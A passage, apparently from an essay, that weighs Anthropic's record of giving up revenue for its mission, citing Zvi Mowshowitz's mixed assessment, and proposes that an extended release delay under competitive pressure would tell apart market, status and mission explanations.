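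The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has a similarly mixed view of the company's record. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that it sometimes makes short-term sacrifices to do the right thing, but adds that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes it has little choice.

Separating the three explanations would require a decision for which they predict different outcomes, such as a delay that safety staff wanted but the founders opposed, and that would hurt the company commercially. The January deadline could lead to a decision close to this. Amodei has promised to extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on safety and security. If a competitor releases a much better model before then, and Anthropic's alignment researchers say that the next Claude isn't ready,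 waiting will be far more expensive than in November. An extension under those conditions would be strong evidence against the market explanation. It would support the status explanation only if it became known that the researchers had changed Amodei's mind.
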